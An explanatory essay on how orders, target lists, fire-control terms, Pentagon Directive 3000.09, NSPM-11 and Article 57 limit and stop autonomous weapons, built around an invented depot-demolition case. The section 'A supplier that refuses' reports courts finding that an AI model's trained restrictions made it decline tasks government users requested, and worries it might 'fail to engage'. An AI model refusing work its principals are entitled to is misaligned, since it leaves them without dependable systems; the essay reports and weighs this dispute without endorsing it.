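# Autonomous weapons and the limits of their authority: target designations, orders, and the instruction to stop

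## How orders and target lists limit what a weapon may attack

The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon system, in substance, as a weapon that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator once a person has activated it. American forces have fielded such weapons since about 1980, including sea mines, anti-ship missiles and air defences for raids too large for a human crew to handle. They all act on permission that people gave beforehand through target lists, search areas, time limits and rules about when force is allowed. This permission is the weapon's mandate. Whether a person can suspend or withdraw it after the weapon has begun depends largely on who that person is, which words they use and whether the weapon can still respond.

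Take an invented case. An army has captured a supply depot that it cannot hold for long. The brigade commander wants nothing useful left behind, so her staff mark 40 items of materiel (military equipment and supplies, as opposed to people) and send in a robot vehicle with the instruction to destroy all materiel designated on the site. The vehicle has destroyed 17 items, and its gun points at the eighteenth, when an officer standing at the fence says stop. Whether anything changes depends on four separate questions:

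1. Does this officer have authority over the vehicle?
2. What does his order cover: the next shot, the 23 items still standing, or the whole mandate?
3. Did the order arrive?
4. Can the weapon still act on it, or has the round already left the barrel?

The eighteenth item is lost if the officer lacks authority, the order does not arrive, it cannot be carried out, or it is read narrowly. These problems need largely different remedies. A clearer line of command would help when an officer belongs to the wrong brigade, but it would not fix a jammed radio.

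### Who can hand down permission to fire

A chain of command is the line of commanders from the most senior officer to the person at the weapon. Orders pass down it and reports pass up. *Maintaining Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Cherry and Johnson, 2020) starts from the US military's definition of command and control as the authority and direction that a properly designated commander exercises over forces assigned or attached to him. Under that definition, somebody must have put the officer in command, and somebody must have placed the vehicle under him. Rank alone meets neither condition, so a visiting colonel may outrank everyone at a depot and still have no authority over its vehicles.

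Air defence divides authority more finely because many weapons operate in the same airspace. The U.S. Army's *Short-Range Air Defense Operations* (2022), a field manual, separates command of the units from control of their fire. Army commanders keep command of their air defence units and cannot delegate it. Engagement authority, the permission to decide whether to engage a target, starts with the joint force commander, who leads all the services in a theatre. He may delegate it to an area air defence commander, who may pass it on to a regional or sector commander, and in some conditions it goes as low as the leader of a single team. The level can differ by type of target, so a team leader might have permission to engage drones while decisions about fixed-wing aircraft are made several levels above him. A battery commander can therefore order her crews to move, dig in and reload but may not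 have permission to fire at a particular helicopter.

A commander who delegates authority can take it back and, by long military custom, stays responsible for what subordinates do with it. The commander also still sets the conditions for using it. The U.S. Army describes rules of engagement as the means by which the area air defence commander retains control of the air battle, since they fix in advance exactly when units may fire, and the commander need not be on the radio for each shot. A commander can also delegate authority in one direction only. Subordinate air defence commanders, for example, may raise the warning level for their own sector but may not lower it.

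Cherry and Johnson compare an autonomous system with a Marine platoon. Both have freedom in how they carry out a mission within set limits. Orders, rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict limit the platoon, while geographic restrictions and safety mechanisms programmed by its makers limit the system. The comparison works well for limits but less well for commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose that lets subordinates act sensibly when the plan fails. Marines who found the depot full of refugees would understand that "destroy everything marked" no longer served the purpose. The vehicle follows its settings, so if nobody wrote one for refugees, the mission's purpose has no effect on what it does.

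The vehicle cannot be blamed either. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, says that American forces long ago gave weapons "their proxy" to select targets at the end of an attack. The same paper records that states in the United Nations weapons talks agreed in 2019 that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of force, so the proxy is a figure of speech. According to the encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026), today's systems are tools that operators use. A court cannot find criminal intent in a machine, so the person who switched it on is a better candidate for blame. The entry also gives the objection that blaming that person may seem unfair if the machine does something nobody could predict. The objection has force, but it concerns which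 humans should answer for the outcome and does not make the machine responsible.

At the depot, the vehicle holds no rank, so it has no authority to defend the mandate against the officer. The conflict is between the brigade commander who gave the mandate and the officer who wants it stopped, and the vehicle's settings determine which of them prevails for the next few seconds.

### How people mark a target

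Designation means marking an object, a class of objects or an area as a permitted target. Artillery has done this by voice for a century. Under the U.S. Marine Corps' *Supporting Arms Observer Spotter and Controller*, a manual for people who direct fire from the ground, a spotter can locate a target for a ship's guns in three ways: by map coordinates and altitude, by direction and distance from his own position, or by a shift from a point that he and the ship already know. He also reports what the target is, how large it is and whether it has cover. In one sample call, the spotter locates a supply depot by a shift from an earlier target, gives its radius as 200 metres, and asks for ten salvos from two guns, or 20 shells. The call doesn't distinguish one truck from another, so everything within that radius is exposed to the fire.

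Weapons with sensors allow narrower designations. An operator can draw a box around an object on a video screen, or load a stored picture for the weapon to compare with its camera image. The designation can also be a signature, a characteristic pattern of sound, heat or radar reflection. The CAPTOR mine, which the US Navy fielded in 1979, used an upward-looking sonar, ignored surface ships and released its torpedo only when it detected a particular type of submarine sound. In the general method CNAS describes, software compares a possible target with a library of approved ones, and the weapon does not attack without a match.

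The brigade commander's phrase "all materiel designated on this site" can mean a list of items (these 40 objects and no others) or a class within an area (anything of these types inside the fence). The two readings may cover exactly the same objects on the first morning, but they differ as soon as a listed object leaves the site or another of the same type arrives.

- A forty-first truck drives in through the gate. The item list does not cover it. The class does, even if the driver is a friendly soldier who has come for spare parts.
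- A listed truck leaves. The class no longer covers it once it is past the fence. The item list still does, unless somebody added a boundary.
- The list runs out after 40 items, and the commander knew that number when she signed. A class has no last item, so only a time limit, an empty magazine or a stop order ends the mission.

A list of individual targets can also become a list of classes when it is programmed into the weapon. A staff officer chooses one particular truck, but the software needs something that a sensor can match. Coordinates go out of date if the truck moves, a picture fits every truck of the same model and colour, and a heat signature doesn't identify an individual truck. The commander may believe she has authorised attacks on 40 objects when the weapon carries 40 descriptions, each of which fits an unknown number of objects.

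Under American policy, a weapon is semi-autonomous if an operator selected the individual target or the specific group of targets, and autonomous if the weapon makes that selection. The CBU-105, a bomb that US forces used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, glides over a group of armoured vehicles and releases 40 submunitions, each of which finds its own vehicle by laser and infrared sensor. Because a person chose the group, the Department of Defense regards the bomb as semi-autonomous. But releasing it from higher up can spread the attack over 15 acres, and at that size an instruction to attack "this group of vehicles" is nearly the same as one to attack "any armoured vehicle on these 15 acres". The two differ in what the operator knew about the ground when he released the bomb.

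LOCAAS was a small flying weapon that the US military developed after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt mobile missile launchers. It could fly out 70 miles, search 62 square miles and destroy anything that matched its target library. It passed its tests, but according to CNAS, defence leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of unintended engagements (attacks on people or objects that nobody meant to attack) was too high, especially as the search area or search time grew. A data link would have let a human send the weapon further instructions, but it would have raised the price and given an enemy a new weakness to exploit.

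### What cuts into the list

No-strike lists and no-fire areas restrict which designated targets a weapon may attack. A no-strike list names objects that the law or the rules of engagement protect, such as hospitals and places of worship. A no-fire area is ground into which nobody may shoot without permission from the headquarters that established it, apart from exceptions such as self-defence. If a clerk mistakenly designates a field ambulance as a target, the no-strike list should exclude it. The software must therefore check the protections after the designations and give the protections priority.

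Rules of engagement are harder to program into a computer than target lists and boundaries. The U.S. Army defines them as directives from competent military authority on the circumstances and limitations under which forces will "initiate and/or continue" combat. Because the rules also cover continuing, permission to attack the first target on a list does not automatically extend to later ones. Circumstances can change between attacks, and the law of war separately requires an attack to be cancelled when they do. A weapon that checks its permissions only at launch cannot follow a rule about whether to continue.

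Adding a target to the no-strike list can therefore also serve as a stop order. If headquarters adds the depot's fuel tanks to the list at noon, it has ordered the vehicle not to attack them, provided the new list reaches the vehicle.

### Free, tight and hold

Air defence crews cannot work from item lists, since nobody knows in advance which aircraft will come. They work from a weapons control status, a standing setting that an area air defence commander or a delegated subordinate declares for a particular area and time. The U.S. Army uses three:

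- Weapons free: units may engage any target that they have not positively identified as friendly.
- Weapons tight: units may fire only at targets that they have identified as hostile under the current rules. This is the normal status.
- Weapons hold: units may fire only in self-defence or when a proper higher authority orders it.

A weapon may attack an unknown object under weapons free but not under weapons tight. Suppose friendly troops at the depot have started to drive some of the captured trucks. Because the trucks are an enemy model, no sensor setting for "friendly" fits them. A robot vehicle on the equivalent of weapons free would fire at them. On weapons tight, the result would depend on whether "hostile" meant an enemy model or an enemy user, which someone would have had to decide beforehand.

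Forces may defend themselves even under weapons hold. The Army requires commanders to take whatever action is necessary to protect their forces and equipment from air or missile attack. This rule is clear for a crew under attack but less clear for an unmanned vehicle. Because the vehicle is itself equipment, a designer could read the rule as permission for it to shoot back while on hold, and the three statuses do not settle whether that reading is correct.

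A status also remains in force after radio contact is lost. When a firing unit loses voice, data and chat contact with higher headquarters, it switches to what the Army calls autonomous operations, which here means a human crew acting on its own, not an autonomous weapon. The crew then bases its decisions on the latest published rules of engagement, so existing permission still applies. If the same rule applied to the robot vehicle and a stop order never arrived, 23 items would remain under a valid mandate.

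A Marine spotter can instead control when a ship fires by adding "at my command" to his call for fire. The ship then reports that it is ready and waits for him to say "fire" before every salvo while he corrects the aim, and before the first salvo of the main bombardment. If his radio fails while the ship is waiting, the ship does not fire. This procedure takes time and occupies a person who can talk to the ship throughout, which are roughly the demands an army hopes to avoid by sending a robot.

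### Cease fire and hold fire

In American air defence, the two phrases have different meanings for a missile already in the air, although they mean the same thing in ordinary speech.

Cease fire, also called cease engagement, is an order for a unit to stop the firing sequence against a designated target. The crew may keep tracking the target and let missiles already in flight intercept it. According to the U.S. Army, the order is normally used to keep two weapon systems from engaging the same target. It saves ammunition and is not meant to protect the target.

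In the Army's definition, hold fire is an emergency order to stop firing and, if technically possible, to prevent missiles already in flight from intercepting. Its main use is to protect friendly or neutral aircraft. The *Intercept Procedures Textbook*, a US Navy training text, defines hold fire as including the destruction of any missiles in flight, with no exception for what is technically impossible. The Army's wording is more accurate, since some missiles accept no commands after launch. For those missiles, hold fire and cease fire have the same physical result.

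The scope of hold fire also varies. The Navy text applies it to a designated target, while the Army's definition mentions no particular target. *MIL-STD-1477C(MI)*, a US military standard for the symbols on crews' displays, has separate markings for hold fire and cease fire. An operator or the system itself can impose either one on a single track, which is the radar record of one object. For units whose weapons can engage automatically, another marking, "engage hold", shows that an automatic engagement is on hold.

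Ships' gun crews use the same words in yet another way. The comparison below draws on the Army manual and *Standard Phraseology*, an undated US Navy information sheet for gunnery officers. A firing solution is the computed data for aiming the gun.

| Order | U.S. Army air defence | US naval gunnery |
|---|---|---|
| Cease fire | Crews stop firing at one designated target; missiles in flight may continue | All firing stops; crews go on tracking but drop the firing solution |
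| Hold fire | Emergency stop; crews must prevent missiles in flight from intercepting, if possible | Crews do not open fire, or stop if they have begun; they keep the firing solution |
| Check fire | Not among the primary fire control orders | A pause after firing has begun; crews keep the solution and stand ready to resume |

"Cease fire" is therefore the milder order for a missile crew and the more final one for a gun crew. If the officer at the depot shouts only "cease fire", the order stops the attack on item 18 under the air defence meaning, but does not affect the other 22 items. Under the naval meaning, it stops the attack on all of them. Human crews handle this ambiguity with training and common sense, and *Standard Phraseology* requires them to repeat orders back word for word. A machine needs one meaning per command, and the people who send the command need to know which meaning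 its makers chose.

### Why more people may stop fire than start it

Opening fire requires authority from the chain of command, but stopping it often does not. Artillery crews know this rule as "check firing". *Check Firing and Cancel Check Firing*, a page from a simulator maker's manual on naval gunfire, states that anyone can command check firing when an unsafe situation becomes apparent, and the ship stops firing instantly. *Standard Phraseology* has a broader order, "Silence", for accidents around the gun itself. Any person who recognises a danger may call it, and everyone freezes in position. On US Army rifle ranges, whoever notices an unsafe condition calls cease fire at once.

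A mistaken stop usually loses a few minutes and perhaps a target, while a mistaken shot may kill someone on the same side, which no later order can undo. The person who notices the danger is also often junior, such as a loader or an observer who happens to be looking the right way. Asking the battery commander and waiting for an answer could take longer than the shell's flight.

This permission, however, covers only unsafe situations, not a junior soldier's view that the target is a poor choice. It also gives nobody the right to resume firing. On a gun deck, the on-site supervisor cancels "Silence" with "Carry On", and on the rifle range, the officer in charge decides when to resume. In the simulator manual's version of check firing, the person who called it must cancel it before the mission can continue, so he can block the mission for as long as he thinks the danger lasts. Even then, the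 mission is only paused. The target stays on the list, and the commander who put it there can have it attacked an hour later.

Stopping is riskier in air defence, because a crew that stops for no good reason may let a missile through to the people it protects. Control over engagements there stays with the holders of engagement authority. The liberal rule for stopping fits best where the target can wait, as at the depot, where a parked truck will still be there after a ten-minute dispute.

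Whether an order to stop works also depends on who can give it. Anyone near a gun can shout to the crew, who can see that he is on their side. Engineers have to give a robot vehicle some other way to receive the order, and if anyone can send the stop signal, so can the enemy. Radio procedure has long guarded against false requests to fire. In the U.S. Marine Corps, the artillery's fire direction centre challenges an observer who makes an initial request, and treats any answer that takes more than 20 seconds as suspect. If stop orders to the vehicle need a similar code, fewer people can give them. One compromise would be to require a code for radio orders but put a switch on the hull that anyone close enough can press. The officer at the fence, out of reach of the switch and without the code, could not then prevent the eighteenth shot, although a human gun crew would have stopped when he shouted.

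## The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons

An American commander's freedom to give a weapon a mandate depends partly on Department of Defense policy. The department's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, replaced a 2012 version and applies to the whole department. It sets conditions for designing and using autonomous weapons, and requires three senior officials to approve some of them first, but it does not ban them. It does not cover mines, cyber weapons or unarmed vehicles, among other things. Because the directive is policy and not a statute, the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. President Donald Trump ordered an update in June 2026.

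### Limits of time, place and use

The directive's general standard requires designers to make sure that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to a weapon's use of force. The department does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, since the right level of judgment changes with the weapon's surroundings. A commander can exercise her judgment beforehand, when she picks the area, hours and targets, so nobody has to control the weapon constantly.

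The directive requires testing and training to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time frame and geographic area consistent with what the commander and operator intend. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or obtain more input from an operator before it continues. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) mentioned only the time frame. It also called for measures that would "ensure" the result, though no test programme can guarantee that for every battlefield.

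Suppose the brigade commander at the depot wants the job finished by dusk and inside the fence. If five trucks are still standing at dusk, the vehicle must stop or ask for instructions. If its radio is dead, it must stop. This works only if someone has entered both limits into the vehicle's settings. The clause also doesn't help an officer who wants to spare the eighteenth item at noon, when the vehicle is on schedule and in the right place.

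The provisions on switching a weapon off are more relevant to his problem. Trained operators must have clear procedures to activate and deactivate the system's functions, and the controls must show them the system's status. But the directive sets no maximum delay for a shutdown and does not require a radio link that survives jamming, and the officer at the fence may not be a trained operator. The department's ethical principles for AI, which form part of the directive, call for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that "demonstrate unintended behavior", but a vehicle that keeps working through its list after the humans have changed their minds is still behaving as intended.

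Operators of an operator-supervised weapon can, by definition, step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The department treats such weapons as only one kind of autonomous weapon, so the directive does not rule out weapons that nobody can override after activation.

The directive also restricts combatant commanders, the senior officers who run American operations in a region or in a field such as space. They must use each weapon as the department designed, tested and approved it. Without specific approval, they may not use or modify a weapon to operate outside the uses that are exempt from senior review. The directive places no comparable restriction on narrowing a weapon's mandate. The brigade commander can take trucks off the list on her own authority, but she needs approval from Washington to turn a weapon that attacks listed trucks into one that looks for trucks.

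### Forty objects, or any truck of this type

Whether the depot vehicle needs that approval depends mostly on how it gets its targets. It is semi-autonomous if an operator gives it a list of 40 particular trucks. It is also semi-autonomous if the operator selects a "specific target group", which the directive limits to a discrete group such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A general class of targets or a particular model of tank does not qualify. A mandate to target "any vehicle of this type inside the fence" therefore makes it an autonomous weapon, even if the mandate covers the same 40 trucks as the list.

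The distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is less strict than it looks, because a weapon counts as semi-autonomous if the department *intends* it to engage only targets that an operator has selected. Such a weapon may still find, track and identify targets, rank the selected ones and choose when to fire. Homing munitions that lock on to a target only after launch also count as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that maximize the chance that the seeker will find only the selected targets when it switches on. The depot vehicle, whose 40 descriptions may fit other trucks, could still be classified as semi-autonomous if the staff had checked that no similar trucks were nearby. If a convoy of the same model arrived an hour later, it would be in danger, but the classification might not change.

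Just Security describes a harder case, in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier. When the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not settle whether the drones may then search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, because the department has not explained how tightly bounded a target group must be. In practice the drones would probably be looking for a type of tank within an area, which the definition excludes, and they might have no way to tell a tank from the original formation from one that had just arrived. If they then attacked unlawfully, it would be unclear whether the commander who approved the first target was responsible.

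Users can also run a weapon with less autonomy than its hardware allows. Anduril, an American arms maker, sells a drone called the Altius that can recognise and track targets by itself. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack or abort, so the same drone could count as autonomous or semi-autonomous depending on how it is used. The depot vehicle might likewise need only a change of settings. The wording of the directive's exemption for semi-autonomous weapons therefore matters, because it covers only those with no mode in which the department intends them to work autonomously.

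### The senior review and its exemptions

An autonomous weapon outside the exempt uses needs approval before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second.

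At the development stage, the reviewers check that the design allows human judgment, keeps engagements within the intended time and area, and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. Before fielding, they need evidence from tests under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures. They also check that operators have clear procedures to deactivate the weapon, that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour, and that lawyers have completed their review.

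A new version of an approved weapon needs a fresh review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those of the approved version. For example, a vehicle approved for isolated desert depots would probably need another review before being used in a city.

Four kinds of use are exempt. In the table, a saturation attack is an attack with more missiles or drones than the defenders can easily handle at once.

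| Exempt use | Does it cover the depot task? |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons with no intended autonomous mode | Yes, if an operator selected the 40 objects |
| Operator-supervised weapons that engage materiel to defend staffed installations or crewed platforms against time-critical or saturation attacks | No, because parked trucks are not attacking anyone |
| Operator-supervised weapons that engage materiel to defend deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels | No, though it could cover a gun that protects the vehicle from attacking drones |
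| Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as some electronic attack | No, because demolition uses kinetic force |

Under these exemptions, an autonomous weapon that uses physical force only against materiel still needs senior review unless it is operator-supervised and defending something. The department does not give its reasons in the directive, but the condition makes sense. The defenders of a ship may have seconds to react, and a missile heading straight for them is unlikely to be a civilian object. At the depot, the staff have hours to choose their targets, and it is hard to tell who is using a parked truck or whether somebody is asleep in the cab. If the vehicle selects trucks by type, it needs the senior review even on a site that everyone believes to be empty.

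An exemption removes only the senior review. Testing, legal review and the rules of engagement still apply. An exemption also does not give anybody permission to fire, so it does not settle whether a robot vehicle may defend itself under weapons hold.

The 2012 version of the directive allowed supervised weapons to defend staffed installations and crewed platforms as long as they did not select humans as targets. In 2023, the Department of Defense extended this exemption to networked defences, so the weapon no longer has to be at the place it protects. It also added an exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles.

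In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. The 2012 directive let the three reviewers request a waiver but kept the legal review compulsory. Now any one of four officials can request it, and the waiver clause no longer mentions the legal review. The services must still obtain legal reviews of the weapons they buy or modify, because another part of the directive requires it. The waiver does not cover that part or the general standard of human judgment. But it does remove the check by officials outside the service that wants the weapon, and the clause sets no end date for the waiver.

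### The missing sentence on lost communications

The Department of Defense's 2012 directive included a rule for lost communications that the 2023 version does not have. It required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that, if communications degraded or failed, they would not select and engage any target that an authorised operator had not already selected. Under that rule, a depot vehicle that lost contact after item 17 could not have started choosing trucks itself.

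The department gave no reason in the new text for leaving the sentence out. It may have considered the rule redundant. A weapon meant to pick new targets when its radio fails has an autonomous mode, so it no longer fits the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons and has to go to the senior reviewers. Under the 2012 version, reviewers could also approve a weapon that fell outside the rule, so on this reading such a weapon needs high-level approval under both versions. The 2023 directive also lists degraded communications and jamming among the causes of failure, and designers must reduce the resulting risk of unintended engagements to an acceptable level. The duty to stop or ask for input applies whether or not the link is working.

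Still, the old sentence gave engineers a test to run. They could cut the link and see whether the weapon selected any new targets. They now have to work out that test from definitions and general duties. A manufacturer could also argue that it never intended the vehicle to choose its own targets and that the vehicle's behaviour after losing contact was a malfunction. The department could reject the weapon for failing too often, but it could no longer cite a sentence that ruled out the design.

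Neither version of the directive would have protected the eighteenth item. The 2012 rule concerned new targets, and an operator had already selected all 40. Under either version, a vehicle that lost its link could keep destroying them until it reached a time or area limit. Both versions would also allow a drone to finish its attack on a selected target after the radio fails, as some Ukrainian drones do.

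### New doctrine and an order to update the directive

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved new doctrine for joint targeting, the procedures by which American forces decide what to attack. The document is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not released it. Bloomberg News reviewed a copy, and NDTV published its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter describes a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". For attacks, this resembles the step from semi-autonomous to operator-supervised weapons. According to the document, the speed of future wars and the progress of rivals "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

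These passages come from a chapter about the future and do not authorize any unit to fire. The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight and leaves commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official was describing the present, so his statement does not contradict the doctrine's forecast. It is harder to reconcile with air defences that can already engage targets automatically, unless he did not count their older software as AI.

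On June 5, 2026, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*. It gave the secretary of war, the administration's title for the defence secretary, 90 days (until September 3) to update Directive 3000.09, and required a review every year afterwards. The department does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest public one, though an unpublished update may exist.

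The memorandum contains no draft wording for the directive. It calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities" and that people can monitor and correct. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains separate assessments of the memorandum by Michael Horowitz and Vinh Nguyen. Horowitz, who formerly directed the Pentagon office that receives requests for the senior review, writes that people already expected an update to the directive and that the pace of technical change justifies one, but that its value depends on its substance, which was unknown when he wrote. Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, wants Congress to write the revised weapons rules into law once the department issues them.

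Just Security says the update should cover software used upstream of the weapon. If an AI system proposed the 40 items at the depot and a tired operator approved the whole list in a minute, the vehicle would still count as semi-autonomous, because an operator had formally selected each target. Yet the software would have made most of the choice before anyone switched the vehicle on. A directive that classifies individual weapons is poorly suited to this arrangement, which the April doctrine makes more likely.

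### A supplier that refuses

In NSPM-11, the White House also requires agencies to make sure that no commercial entity can prevent the use of an AI system on which American forces depend, disable it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Nguyen and Horowitz both connect this requirement to a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude.

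The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and argued that AI is not yet reliable enough for such weapons. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, which shut it out of military contracts. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation two to one. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail.

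The majority relied on more than a contract clause. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the judges found Anthropic had trained restrictions into Claude, and that these had stopped the model from doing tasks that government users requested. Katsas considered it reasonable to worry that a defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law to address threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product.

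But in August Anthropic won a separate case in San Francisco, where Judge Rita Lin struck down a parallel designation under another law and found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. Anthropic then asked the full Washington court to reconsider its ruling (Varona, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, 2026). On November 18 the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

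The department's own Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to stop in some circumstances, but in this dispute the department objects to a company choosing those circumstances. A supplier has no place in the chain of command, so its refusal is not a stop order in the military sense, although either may keep the gun from firing. A brigade commander who knows that the vehicle will never select trucks for itself can plan around the limit, but if she discovers it only when the vehicle halts in front of item 1, she effectively has a broken weapon. Anthropic announced its two limits, which weakens the comparison with sabotage. The Pentagon's better argument is that trained restrictions can also block tasks that nobody meant to exclude, and the majority relied on evidence that Claude had already declined government requests.

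### The new command and the case for speed

Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30, 2026, to build and supply drones and robots for all the services. In The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, he argues that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it" and that cheap computing and commercial manufacturing have spread precise, low-cost weapons. The command is still being planned, and an internal memo of November 30 set October 1, 2027, as the date for initial operating capability, as Vincent reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). The planners were to nominate a commander by January 7, 2027. Congress must authorise a new unified combatant command, but according to the memo, the defence secretary could delegate his existing authorities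 if no legislation came.

Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities", which could include buying weapons. Its commander might then develop autonomous weapons as well as use them. Special Operations Command already has both roles under Directive 3000.09, and its commander must still submit weapons for senior review. If the update keeps that arrangement, the new commander could not approve a wider mandate for his own drones.

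The department has two arguments for speed, and they support different changes. The April doctrine concerns reaction time in battle, where waiting for a human decision may mean losing the engagement. This is persuasive for missile defence, which the directive largely exempts from senior review, but weak for attacking a depot full of parked trucks. Hegseth's complaint about process concerns how long a weapon takes to reach the troops. Senior review can delay that, but it does not slow firing once the weapon is in service, and the department can already waive the review in an emergency. Drones account for an estimated 70 per cent of Russian casualties in the war in Ukraine, which is good evidence for buying cheap drones in large numbers but much weaker evidence for letting them choose targets, because people fly those drones by remote control.

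UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which he considers "morally repugnant". Campaigners ask for "meaningful human control", a stricter standard than the directive's "appropriate" judgment. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American privacy group, objects to NSPM-11. Its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses the memorandum's assurances about constitutional rights as lip service. Horowitz finds more continuity than change in the memorandum, which still holds commanders accountable. He doubts the implementation, because such a system works only if the people who enforce it respect institutional checks, and many in Congress do not trust this White House to do so.

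## The duty to cancel an attack, and the treaty talks on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon can rewrite its directive, but a commander who sets a weapon's mandate must also follow the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law. The rule closest to a stop order is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It requires attackers to take precautions to protect civilians before an attack, and to cancel or suspend the attack if they find out that it would be unlawful. No treaty covers autonomous weapons as a class, although the mine treaties cover one old type. States have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014. In November 2026 they agreed to continue for two more years, but did not decide whether the result will be legally binding.

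### Who must take precautions

Article 57 begins with a general duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians and civilian objects. It then assigns tasks to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and must choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm. Under the rule of proportionality, they must not launch an attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. At the depot, these tasks fall to the brigade commander and the staff officers who chose the 40 items.

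Paragraph 2(b) requires an attack to be cancelled or suspended, even after planning is finished, if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military or has special protection, as a hospital does, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The clause does not specify who must act. The Red Cross's 1987 commentary on the protocol applies it above all to the people carrying out the attack, who are usually the first to see a mistake. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the duty binds only people who have both the authority and the practical ability to stop the attack. The officer at the fence might notice a family sheltering behind the eighteenth truck but have neither the authority nor the ability to stop it.

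Paragraph 2(b) covers only a few reasons for stopping. If the officer wants to save the truck for its spare parts, he cannot rely on Article 57 and has to rely on his place in the chain of command.

Russia, China, Britain and France have joined the protocol. The United States, India, Israel, Turkey, Pakistan and Iran have not, but they are still bound by customary law, the rules that states follow because they consider them legally binding. According to *Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013), Article 57 and most of the protocol's other rules on attacks reflect customary law. The United States accepts a duty to take feasible precautions when it plans and conducts attacks. But Turkey's delegate told the Geneva talks in September 2026, according to a United Nations machine transcript, that Turkey could accept a text containing such rules without acknowledging that they were settled custom.

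### A weapon that nobody can stop

The duty to cancel suggests a simple argument against weapons that accept no commands after activation. Attackers must stop an attack when certain facts emerge, and nobody can stop such a weapon, so activating one would break the law.

In that form the argument would also outlaw artillery, because gunners cannot call back a shell. The states that negotiated Article 57 did not ban artillery. Gunners can comply by checking the target just before they fire, since little can change before the shell lands. The depot vehicle, however, might operate for six hours. A judgement that was sound at dawn may be wrong by ten o'clock, when villagers come in to look for fuel, and a vehicle without a receiver would keep shooting. The argument is therefore strong against long missions in places where civilians may turn up, but weak against a weapon that strikes seconds after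 activation.

Schmitt and Thurnher, two lawyers at the US Naval War College when they wrote, defend autonomous weapons by arguing that Article 57 applies to these weapons in full but requires attackers to do only what is feasible, meaning what is practicable in the circumstances. The test is whether a reasonable attacker in the same position would have done more. They also argue that, for the immediate future, humans will still decide whether an attack is proportionate, by sending the weapon to a particular place, programming it, or changing its criteria remotely, for instance after a report of displaced civilians in the area.

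Schmitt and Thurnher apply this reasoning to verifying targets and weighing civilian harm. If it also applied to the duty to cancel an attack, a commander who cannot recall the vehicle could comply in advance. She could choose an empty site, a short mission and a narrow target list, so that she would be unlikely to need to recall it.

The wording of the protocol makes that extension harder. The word "feasible" appears in the duties to verify targets and to choose weapons, but not in the duty to cancel. The customary version of the rule, as set out in a 2005 Red Cross study, does include it, requiring each side to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack. The defence therefore fits the United States, which is bound only by the customary rule, better than it fits most parties to the treaty. Britain's declaration gives Britain a similar defence, since it is not practically possible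 to stop a weapon that has no receiver. But an army could then escape the duty by leaving out the receiver, which seems contrary to the purpose of the rule.

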